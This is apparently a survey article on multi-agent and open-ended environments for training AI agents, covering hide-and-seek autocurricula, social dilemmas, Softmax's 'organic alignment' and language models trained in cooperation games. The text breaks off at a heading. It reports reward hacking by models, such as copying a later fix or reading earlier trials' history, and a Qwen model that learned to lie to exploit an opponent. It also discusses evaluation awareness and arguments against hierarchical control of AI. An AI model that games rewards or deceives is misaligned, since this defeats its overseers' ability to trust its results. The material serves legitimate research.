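# Open-ended multi-agent and long-running environments for training and evaluating AI models

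## What these environments are and why researchers use them

Multi-agent, long-running and open-ended environments are settings in which AI models act alongside other models or people, often for days or months, with no single task whose completion ends the run. They range from simple computer games to simulated towns, shops and group chats. Researchers use them to train models or to observe how already trained models behave. The word "open-endedness" comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the growing variety of biological evolution in software. Work with language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots, came later. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Smallville, a simulated village from 2023 whose inhabitants all ran on one model and lived for at most seven simulated days.

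### One task, one score, a reset

Researchers usually train agents in a much more confined way. An agent is an AI model that acts repeatedly in an environment, through tools or moves, and sees the results. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), a toolkit of standard training environments, divides this experience into episodes. Each episode starts from a randomly drawn state and runs until the environment reaches an end state, then the environment resets. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise the total reward per episode.

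Developers now train language models in much the same way. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe the process. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a code repository, and an automated grader, such as a set of software tests, scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make successful strategies more likely. It does this by comparing attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from tasks it always passes or always fails.

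Testing works the same way, except that the model's weights don't change. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends starting every trial from a clean environment, because anything left over from earlier trials distorts the score. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history from earlier trials. The guide also notes that a score always measures the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. One Claude model scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found grading errors and ambiguous tasks, and the model scored 95% once these were fixed and it had a less restrictive scaffold.

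Training on a limited set of tasks with a fixed reward strengthens whatever behaviour raises that reward, including unwanted shortcuts. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the corrected code in a later version of the repository and copy it. The tests pass and the model gets the same score as it would for an honest repair, so training reinforces the copying. Barber and Denain's interviewees described this case, and they consistently named resistance to reward hacking (getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured) as the main mark of a good environment, even though models had become better behaved over the preceding year. Shortcuts can also develop without cheating. Anthropic warns that developers who test only whether a model searches the web when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything.

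### Other agents

An environment is multi-agent when two or more agents act in it and each one's actions affect the others' situation. In *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) count everything outside an agent as its environment, including other agents and users. The agents that share an environment are its population, which is homogeneous if they all run on the same model and mixed if they don't.

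The best-known argument for adding other agents is that each agent's improvement gives the others a new problem to solve. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call the resulting self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, they imagine a solitaire game in which one player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places a white stone after each black one turns this game into Go, which has barely more rules but has occupied people for millennia. Self-play, in which a model trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, is the simplest way to produce an autocurriculum.

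Researchers also use these environments because people otherwise have to build each new training task, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues named the "problem problem". Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the cost of a single task at $200 to $2,000. Agents that create challenges for one another might supply some of the variety in tasks without that expense.

### Time without a reset

An environment is long-running when its state and its agents' memories persist over many hours, days or months without a reset. In OpenAI's Neural MMO, for example, many small agents forage and fight in a game world that never resets, and they all learn at the same time.

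A language model's weights do not change as it works, so the scaffold has to store anything the model needs to remember as text and put it back in the model's context later. Akkil and colleagues give their agents a timestamped record of events, diaries in which each agent summarises its own recent past, and a file on every other agent that notes alliances, conflicts and trust. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tests how much such stores help by running 20 models through the same 18 environments, once with saved experience and once without.

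According to Akkil and colleagues, researchers use these environments because most tests of agents resemble exams, with a discrete task and a score within minutes or hours, while companies want agents that work for weeks or months among other agents. A small bias in how an agent uses a tool or takes risks may not matter in an hour, but over weeks the agent's own memory and the reactions of other agents can magnify it. A good test needs more than length. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for interruptions, outdated observations, expiring passwords, other actors working at the same time, and tasks that the agent should cancel instead of finishing. It also warns that memory can preserve mistakes, and describes a system that consistently remembers a false inference as "persistent but unsafe".

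### Open-endedness

An open-ended environment keeps producing situations that are new to an observer and yet learnable. The most precise common version of this idea is that of Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be game strategies, texts or inventions. An observer who has seen everything up to time t predicts the artifact at a later time T, and ℓ(t, T) is the loss, meaning how wrong the prediction turns out to be. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

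- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. With knowledge frozen at time t, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

(E stands for the average over chance.) Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who reads the papers of another laboratory. With invented numbers for the student's error, it might look like this:

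| The student has read | Error in predicting paper 20 | Error in predicting paper 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 papers | 4 | 7 |
| 15 papers | 2 | 5 |

The error grows along each row, which is novelty, and shrinks down each column, which is learnability. Unlike the laboratory, a television showing random static is not open-ended. Once the viewer has learned the statistics of the static, the error stays flat along each row, because minute 40 is no harder to predict than minute 20. A television that somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels isn't open-ended either. The surprises continue, but the error stops shrinking down the columns because old channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

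An environment can also run forever without being open-ended. Leibo and colleagues describe a population whose members learn to play something like rock-paper-scissors. Rock becomes common, so paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. The agents never stop adapting, yet after a few cycles an observer has seen every challenge the game offers. A simulated shop that sold the same goods to the same customers for a year would likewise be long-running but not open-ended. Conversely, Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that learned by self-play, as open-ended for human observers, even though each game ended and the board was cleared. Their reason is that it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from.

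Most real systems are open-ended only for a while. AdA, an agent trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion possible variants, showed little that was new after about a month of training. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play in Go would find no novelty in any Go program. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) notes that the definition is subjective and compares it with alternatives based on evolution and on search, but still adopts it because it suits machine learning.

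Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a more serious objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, which is that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose to measure how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and to call an environment open-ended only if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. This test is strict enough to exclude a row of 1,000 slot machines with unknown payouts, because naming the best one takes about 10 bits of information however long anyone plays. Zhu and Van Roy work this out only for "bandit" problems of this kind, which are very different from a simulated town of language models.

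Richer worlds have produced similar results, however. *TerraLingua* (2026) let language-model agents leave written artifacts for one another. Two variants, one with abundant resources and one in which artifacts cost something to make, had higher rates of novelty than the standard world, but their artifacts were less complex (0.63 and 0.60 on a combined scale, against 0.68). The extra novelty was mostly noise that later artifacts did not build on. When agents are reported to keep producing new things, it is therefore worth checking whether they also build on them.

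### When agents' interests conflict

Many shared environments contain a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows the payoffs used in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), with A's payoff first in each cell and B's second.

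| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns one point more by defecting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both therefore defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

Let R be the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff for a lone defector and S the payoff for the "sucker" who cooperates with a defector. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two motives to defect: greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The remedy depends on the motive, because a believable promise to cooperate removes fear but not greed. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) still uses greed and fear in this sense, for games in which the players' payoffs differ.

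In an environment with space and time, agents have to learn which behavior is selfish, because no single action is defined as defecting. The 2017 paper describes a game in which two agents collect apples for one point each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. After 40 million steps of training, agents that had learned where apples were scarce fired often, while those trained where apples were plentiful fired less. Since firing earned no points, the aggression came from competition for apples.

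### Training and evaluation

Those agents became aggressive because training changed their weights, whereas a model's weights stay fixed during an evaluation. If a language model behaves differently on day ten of a simulation than on day one, the cause is what the scaffold has put in its context, such as its own notes, messages from others and the changed state of the world. Without that material, the model would behave as it did on day one. An evaluation can therefore show how a model behaves among other agents, but not how training in that environment would change it.

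The same environment can be used for both training and evaluation. The organisers of the *Workshop on Scaling Environments for Agents* at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, described environments as the essential "data" from which agents learn, not merely as testing grounds. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. But the environments being sold are mostly tasks with a clear end and a grader. Most published cases in which language models share a world for a long time are evaluations. *ASIWorld* (2026), for instance, puts 14 agents into a new survival game at the same moment and leaves them alone for seven hours.

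Part of the reason is probably that training takes many attempts. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before a task was useful for training. Akkil and colleagues' towns ran for 15 days in real time, so even 64 copies running in parallel would take 15 days to produce one round of comparisons, and researchers would still have to decide what counts as success in a town. Evaluation doesn't require so many runs, but it has other problems, including evaluation awareness, which is a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

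### Two expectations

Some researchers build these worlds in the hope that long exposure to a variety of other agents will broaden an agent's behaviour, so that it cannot get by on one shortcut. OpenAI rewarded its Neural MMO agents only for each moment they stayed alive. Agents trained in larger crowds explored more of the map, and they consistently outperformed agents from smaller crowds when the researchers merged the worlds. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, trained agents on the combinations of opponent and terrain that most exposed their weaknesses, to prepare them for opponents and places they had never met. Huang and colleagues regard diversity of tasks and environments as the foundation of adaptable agents. All of this depends on transfer, which means that behaviour learned in training carries over to settings that were not part of it. *From Language Models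 to World-Acting Systems* calls on researchers to report which behaviours transfer and which merely exploit quirks of the artificial world.

One worry is that competition and peer influence distort behaviour. The apple game is an early example of competition having this effect. On peer influence, Akkil and colleagues report that agents running on the same model acted differently in a town that included agents on other models than in a town without them. They conclude that an agent's alignment, roughly how closely it follows its designers' intentions, depends partly on the population around it. When its neighbours' conduct changes how closely an agent follows rules, the change is called normative drift.

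Both expectations can be correct, because an agent can become more capable and treat other agents worse in the same run. OpenAI measured survival, and its agents learned better ways to find food and the best distances for attacking. A single score for success would show only the improvement in capability.

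## Agents trained from scratch in shared game worlds

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum is OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek. The agents started with random weights and no knowledge of objects, language or the game. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, they learned to build shelters, break into them and prevent break-ins, without being rewarded for touching objects. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) also tested whether any of this learning was useful outside the game, but those results were less impressive.

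### The rules

One to three hiders face one to three seekers in a simulated area with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it, or lock the object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

Each game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to run away or move objects. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. If the hiders stay hidden throughout, each earns 144 points. If a seeker finds one after 100 scoring steps and keeps it in view, each hider ends with 100 − 44 = 56. Agents that stray too far outside the play area lose 10 points.

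All the agents ran on copies of one small neural network with 1.6 million adjustable numbers (today's language models have billions), but each agent acted only on what it could see. During training, a second network with a view of the whole map estimated how well a game was going. When the researchers restricted the second network's view too, the agents never got past the third of the six stages below with the same amount of computing.

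### Six strategies

| Stage | Which team changes | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders | They push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | They drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | They first move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
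| Box surfing | Seekers | They climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | They lock every box and ramp before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy to emerge, but seekers then learned to surf on boxes. An oversight in the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could grab it and move forward with it.

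The hiders' defence only partly worked. Teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence. Larger teams divided the work, for example with each hider fetching a box for the same shelter. But two hiders locked only 25% more boxes than one, and three locked only 36% more.

### How the sequence arises

Let h be the hiders' current behaviour, s the seekers' current behaviour, and V(h, s) the hiders' average score when the two play each other. Ignoring the penalty for straying, the seekers' average score is −V(h, s). Training adjusts h to raise V against the current seekers, and adjusts s to lower V against the current hiders. The scoring rule stays fixed, but the best behaviour for each side depends on what the other does, so each side faces a new problem whenever the other learns something.

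The ramps are an example of this. While hiders only run away, a seeker gains nothing by moving a ramp. Once hiders wall themselves in, chasing stops working and the seekers lose a point at nearly every step. In a few of the millions of games, a seeker happens to leave a ramp against a fort, climb it and see inside. Seekers score better in those games, so training makes those actions more likely. As seekers get good at this, forts protect the hiders less. A hider that happens to push a ramp out of reach during the preparation time now does better than one that only builds. Hiders could not have learned this earlier, because moving a ramp away earned them nothing until seekers used ramps.

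Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with a common way of encouraging a single agent to explore, rewarding it for reaching situations it has rarely seen. The agent moved boxes often when the researchers measured novelty only by the boxes' positions. When they also counted rotation, speed and the other agents, it moved boxes far less, because it could find novelty almost anywhere. People therefore had to decide in advance which kinds of novelty were interesting. Hide-and-seek didn't require that decision, because only changes that affected an agent's opponents were worth learning.

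### Why it stalls or cycles

An autocurriculum stops when neither side can find a change in strategy that improves its results. Sometimes this happens because the rules allow no new useful strategies. Baker and colleagues think their game probably has no seventh stage unless someone adds to the game.

An autocurriculum can stop early when the world has too little variety. With random walls and rooms, all six stages appeared even when each team had one member and the number and shape of the boxes never changed. Without walls, the agents reached four stages if team sizes and boxes varied, and only two if each team had one member. In some of the less varied worlds, hiders ended up running away while carrying a box as a shield. At least in this comparison, varied surroundings helped the autocurriculum more than additional players did.

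Agents may also fail to find a better strategy because it is too different from their current one. In one variant, hiders earned extra points for eating food that kept reappearing at random places in a central square, so they needed a fort that enclosed the whole square. When the square's sides were one sixth as long as the playing area's, they learned to build one after 15 billion time steps. At one fifth, it took 45 billion. At one quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort. Presumably a half-finished large fort earned less than a finished small one, so the agents could not improve gradually from one to the other.

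Cycling has a different cause. In the rock-paper-scissors populations described earlier, each new strategy beats the current one but loses to an older one. Self-play against only the latest opponent does not reward an agent for beating older strategies, so the agent can forget how to beat them, and those strategies then start winning again. Hide-and-seek progressed instead of cycling, probably because its later strategies include the earlier ones. A hider that locks every ramp and box still builds a fort, and would still beat a seeker that can only chase. In games without this property, researchers often keep old versions of the agents as opponents, so that an agent scores worse if it forgets how to beat them.

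The score alone does not reliably show which of these is happening. V stays flat whether both teams improve equally or both have stopped learning. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

### Exploiting the simulator

Surfing was one of several exploits. Hiders also ran out of the play area while shielding themselves with boxes, and agents took advantage of small inaccuracies in the simulated physics. In another variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in with boxes.

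Trapping the seekers broke no rule, and it pleasantly surprised the researchers. But the same process leads a coding model to copy a finished fix. Whether people call the result creative or reward hacking depends on what they wanted from the task.

Unlike a fixed task, competition can give opponents a reason to stop an exploit. Surfing harmed the hiders, so they learned to prevent it, whereas a fixed grader would have kept rewarding it indefinitely. This only works for exploits that harm an opponent who is able to stop them. Seekers couldn't stop hiders from leaving the map, so the only deterrent was the penalty that the researchers had written into the rules.

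### Five transfer tests

To find out what the agents had learned in general, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and controls. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents trained by novelty-seeking exploration and agents with no earlier training. In four of the tasks, all the agents could learn as they performed the task. In the fifth, a counting task, the researchers froze the network and trained only a small add-on that read out its answer.

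| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall to the left or right, then state how many went each way | Slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
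| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, but slower to learn |

As the last row shows, hundreds of millions of games around shelters gave these agents no advantage in building one around something else. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents carried over ways of perceiving the scene, but that their skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse.

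The researchers also tested agents saved at each of the six stages. On lock and return, agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first, so memory and navigation seem to have improved. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use any tool, did about as well as later ones. Agents from the first stage were excellent at counting, but performance then deteriorated. Agents that had gone through more strategies were therefore not reliably more capable. The differences between groups were small, and most of the comparisons rest on three training runs each.

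### More agents, and unfamiliar ones

Hide-and-seek worlds had at most six agents and lasted 240 steps. Neural MMO, the OpenAI game world described in the previous section, was persistent and had much larger populations. Its researchers merged separate worlds to compare the agents from each.

Merging the worlds brought agents together with strangers, which is an important test because a group that has always trained together can do well for reasons that do not carry over to new partners. For example, two robots that learn to pass each other in a corridor by both keeping left will never collide and will get a perfect joint score, but either will crash into a newcomer that keeps right. Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind published in 2021, made this kind of check routine. Researchers train a group of agents in a game, then place some of them in it with background agents they have never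 met, and score how well the trained agents do. The games include social dilemmas, so the trained agents may meet partners that exploit them as well as partners that merely have different habits.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner at the first meeting, with no further training. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes agents that trained purely by self-play, but across many different environments. They then cooperated successfully with people and with agents produced by the leading competing methods, including in environments they had not seen before. These results challenge the widespread view among researchers that self-play is insufficient. That view rests on the argument that an agent that only meets copies of itself has no reason to learn anyone else's habits, which makes training with a variety of partners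 the obvious approach.

A plausible explanation is that private conventions depend on the details of a layout. "Keep left" works in one corridor but fails where the left side is blocked, so robots that must cope with thousands of layouts do better by watching each other and giving way. These habits also work with an unfamiliar partner. Baker and colleagues' result about walls is consistent with this, although they measured the number of strategies, not cooperation. Both findings suggest that a designer who wants broad behaviour should vary the world before adding more agents.

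The result applies to cooperative games, in which partners share a goal and the difficulty is coordinating. It does not show how such agents would treat a partner that gains by betraying them.

*Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) is a newer benchmark that puts several learning agents into Craftax, an open-ended game of survival and crafting. It runs fast enough for very large experiments. ALEM, a teamwork benchmark for language models covered in a later section, uses similar game rules.

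### Organic alignment

The researchers discussed so far treat cooperation as a skill that agents need to score well. Softmax, a San Francisco start-up founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, wants to make it the basis of AI alignment. Shear previously ran Twitch and was briefly interim head of OpenAI. In a launch interview excerpted in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, he described "organic alignment" as peers finding their roles in a greater whole while keeping their individual identities. He contrasted this with the "hierarchical" alignment that most AI companies pursue through steering and control.

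Softmax's *scaling alignment* argues that all alignment between individuals consists of shared goals. A liver cell and a muscle cell do different things, but both serve the flourishing of the body, and people form families, teams and nations in a similar way. It also argues that control from above works only as long as the rules, or the person in charge, are right. The smarter the subordinate, the more likely the rules or the person in charge are to be wrong, so control works best on weak AI systems, where people need it least. Organic alignment is supposed to work better as agents get smarter, because a smarter agent is better at working out its role among others. On this view, agents can learn to do so only by living among other agents that are also learning, in a world where everyone's role keeps shifting. Softmax plans to start with small groups in simple games, treat each successful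 group as a larger agent, train those larger agents together, and repeat the process until the agents can form the same relationship with humans.

In the discussion of *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a defender of the approach also argues that any fixed specification of good behaviour is a simplified model of goodness, and will fail in situations far from those its writers imagined. An AI that simply obeys people is no safer in the long run, because eventually someone will give it a bad order or it will misread a good one. On this view, the only stable outcome is an AI that sees itself as part of human civilisation and chooses to care about it. The defender accepts that this method cannot produce an AI that follows a given specification. The critic in that discussion considered producing such an AI the whole point of alignment.

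*Origins of Trust*, an October 2026 essay by Bloomin and Shear, is about trust in AI systems. According to its summary in Softmax's *Essays and research*, every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and there are two theories of where that trust comes from.

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) applies Softmax's thesis to language models. The essay starts from a poll that spread on Twitter, in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. Everyone who presses red survives, but those who press blue survive only if more than half of all people press blue. Models that answered quickly often chose blue, while models that reasoned at length more often chose red, because red is never worse for one's own survival. Agarwal cautions that small changes in wording alter the answers.

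Agarwal considers the argument for pressing red valid but incomplete, because the best choice depends on what everyone else does. If 10% of people press blue, 10% die. If 49% do, 49% die, but if 51% do, nobody dies. The worst case is a divided population whose members can't predict one another. Agarwal therefore wants models to learn in social environments that reward them for reasoning about how others reason and for sustaining cooperation. He compares this with programming, where models learned a good deal by reading code but became reliable only after training that had them run code and see whether it worked.

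One weakness of that comparison is that no test of how well agents cooperate is as clear as the tests a program passes or fails. Whoever builds the environment has to choose a score for cooperation, and agents can exploit that score in the same ways as any other.

### Softmax's games

Softmax's *the alignment league benchmark* describes a suite of games that draws random teams from a population of agents and uses team scores to identify agents that improve their teams' results. If teams with agent A average 60 points and teams without it average 50, the difference can't be due to A having better partners, because the teams are chosen at random.

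In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, robots called Cogs work together on an asteroid to gather resources, manage their energy and run machines. They must also fend off a hostile swarm called the Clips. The Cogs can communicate only by moving and by showing symbols such as a heart, so they have to infer each other's plans and make their own clear. Deep Tech Week's *Softmax* describes the game as a contest for territory between teams, with specialised roles such as miner and scout.

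This design can measure whether an agent is a useful teammate. It is less suited to testing organic alignment, a theory about how agents learn when to take on a shared goal, because the collective score gives teammates the same goal from the start and they only have to learn how to coordinate. An agent can also raise its team's score just by mining quickly. Softmax intends to add human players and games in which agents have to develop shared goals themselves. Neither its account of the benchmark nor Agarwal's essay reports training results, so the claim that living among other learners produces lasting shared goals is still a hypothesis.

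### When attack is easier than defence

Shear has said that an agent that already shares the group's goals will stay aligned more reliably as it gets smarter. A critic on Twitter asked whether this holds only if attackers don't have too great an advantage over defenders. Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, it can collapse once someone finds an attack that the others cannot survive.

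In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4. Suppose two agents play repeatedly, with probability d of another round after each one, and each cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Steady cooperation earns each agent 3/(1 − d) points on average. An agent that defects gets 4 points once and 1 point in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good whenever d ≥ 1/3.

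If the first defection has a probability q of permanently disabling the victim, after which the attacker collects 4 points every round, the condition for cooperation becomes d(1 − q) ≥ 1/3. At q = 0.5, d must be at least 2/3. Once q reaches 2/3, cooperation would require d to be at least 1. Since d is always below 1, attacking then has the higher expected payoff.

Shear replied that organic alignment at scale needs individuals who try to stay aligned and are good at it, and a group immune system that steps in when they fail. He compared failures of organic alignment to cancer, and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups. In his terms, an AI that tries to grow without limit and take over everything is already cancerous. In the calculation above, an immune system corresponds to other agents that keep q low. The critic answered that if attackers have a large enough advantage, such a defence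 will be very weak and create a false sense of security.

I think the critic is right that this moves the burden onto the defence. Shear's reply explains what a stable group would need, but not why a group of AI systems and humans would have it. Even bodies with very good immune systems get cancer. Agarwal concedes that agents in a multi-agent world might enter an arms race and learn faster to defect and hide their motives. Another objection in the discussion of *Alignment first, intelligence later* is that AIs could align well with each other and come to regard humans as parasites, which a high team score among AI agents would not reveal.

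### From small agents to language models

The hide-and-seek agents started with no knowledge and learned everything from the reward and their opponents. A language model starts with training on an enormous amount of human writing, including descriptions of forts, betrayals and game theory. It may need far fewer attempts to find a strategy, and it may have habits of fairness that it didn't learn from any game, as the quick votes for blue perhaps indicate. We can therefore infer very little about language models from the number of hide-and-seek stages or the number of games in each.

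The results about training itself are more likely to carry over to language models, since developers train them in much the same way. Language models would probably exploit flaws in a shared world at least some of the time. The transfer tests also give reason to doubt that skill in a game automatically becomes skill elsewhere. By October 2026, Softmax was running leagues in which people enter coding agents such as Claude and Codex, and was telling those people that the cooperation and negotiation skills learned there carry over into the real world. To check that claim, someone would have to train a language model in such games and then measure its conduct in settings outside the training, as the experiments in the next section do.

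## Training language models in games of cooperation and conflict

A language model can learn from a game much as it learns from a coding task, with the rules of the game as the grader. In a game, though, the score also depends on another player, which may be learning at the same time. Since 2025, researchers have trained mostly small models this way, and some have checked whether the results carry over to other opponents, other games or ordinary tasks.

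### Why the target moves

As with coding tasks, the training algorithm compares several attempts, which here are games with the same starting conditions. If an agent earns 30 points in one game and averages 20 in the others, its advantage in that game is +10, and training makes its actions in that game more likely.

That judgement holds only for the opponent the agent faced. If the opponent is also learning, it will have changed by the next round of training, and the agent will have improved its response to the earlier version.

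This kept producing new strategies in hide-and-seek, but in a social dilemma it tends to make both agents defect. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0. If both agents cooperate at random in 80% of rounds, cooperating scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points on average and defecting scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, so both learn to defect more. When each cooperates in only 20% of rounds, cooperating scores 0.6 and defecting 1.8, so they defect still more. Their average score falls from about 2.8 points each per round to 1.

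### Training on each model's own reward

Small neural networks have behaved like this since the 1990s. Language models might not, because they start with norms of fairness from human writing. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this on open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models played three two-player games, each ten rounds long:

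- **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma**, with the payoffs above. The instructions call the choices A and B and never name the game, so that a model can't simply recall the textbook answer.
- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both can see all the values. If their claims exceed the supply, they receive items in proportion to what they claimed.
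- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points, the other at 1. Each sends one message and then makes a claim. Both hands become public before the next round.

In Trust-and-Split, players who tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more earn a combined 100 points per round, or 50 each on average. If both claim all the coins, each gets five and averages (50 + 5) / 2 = 27.5 points.

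Every model trained on its own reward ended up playing greedily in all three games. Some Qwen models cooperated better for a while and then stopped. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

Lying appeared when Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against an opponent that could not learn, OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B running at low reasoning effort. After about 50 updates, the Qwen model began to gain at its opponent's expense, sometimes by falsely insisting that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Both opponents that the researchers exploited in this way are weak by late-2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence about whether the best current models would fall for the same trick. Still, rewarding the Qwen model for points was enough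 to produce lying that nobody had asked for.

One remedy is to reward each agent for the two players' combined score. Agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points when playing each other, almost the maximum. But they got only 17.5 points against greedy agents, which got 50.6.

### Taking the other player's learning into account

Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm for small networks. It changes how much credit agent 1 receives for a move at time t:

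C_t = A¹_t + βγ A²_t Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A¹_k

A¹_t is agent 1's advantage from the move, and A²_t is the other player's. The sum adds up agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most because γ is slightly below 1. The added term multiplies this sum by the other player's advantage, and β sets the term's weight, so β = 0 gives ordinary training. As a result, a move that helps the other player gets more credit when agent 1's recent rounds have gone well and less when they have gone badly.

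For example, suppose cooperating now gives agent 1 an advantage of −1 and agent 2 an advantage of +2, while defecting reverses both signs. With β = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and one earlier round, the added term is 1.62 in size, and its sign depends on that round:

| Agent 1's advantage in the earlier round | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 + 1.62 = 0.62 | 1 − 1.62 = −0.62 |
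| −2 | −1 − 1.62 = −2.62 | 1 + 1.62 = 2.62 |

Ordinary training would favour defecting in both rows. The added term is derived from the assumption that the opponent chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. If agent 1 is generous only after agent 2 has treated it well, agent 2 gains by treating agent 1 well and learns to do so. An earlier method, LOLA, modelled the opponent's learning directly, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment requires access to the other player's rewards, but only during training.

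The researchers also had agents play half their training games against earlier versions of themselves. This didn't produce cooperation on its own, since with β = 0 every run still became greedy. The average points per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| What the agent trained on | With a copy of itself | Against greedy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' combined reward | 49.9 | 17.5 (opponent: 50.6) |
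| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 (opponent: 30.0) |

Advantage Alignment protected the agents but reduced their gains from cooperation. It did not make them generous to everyone. In Split No-Comm, they scored 134 points in games with unconditional cooperators, who scored about 103.

In a harder test, the researchers trained a new agent to maximize its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The new agent could search for weaknesses, as the Qwen model had done with GPT-OSS-120B, but it learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that the strategy resists exploitation, at least by this kind of search. The training is less reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs using the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down into malformed text. All the games had two players, so punishing a defector never harmed a third player.

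### One cooperative member in a team

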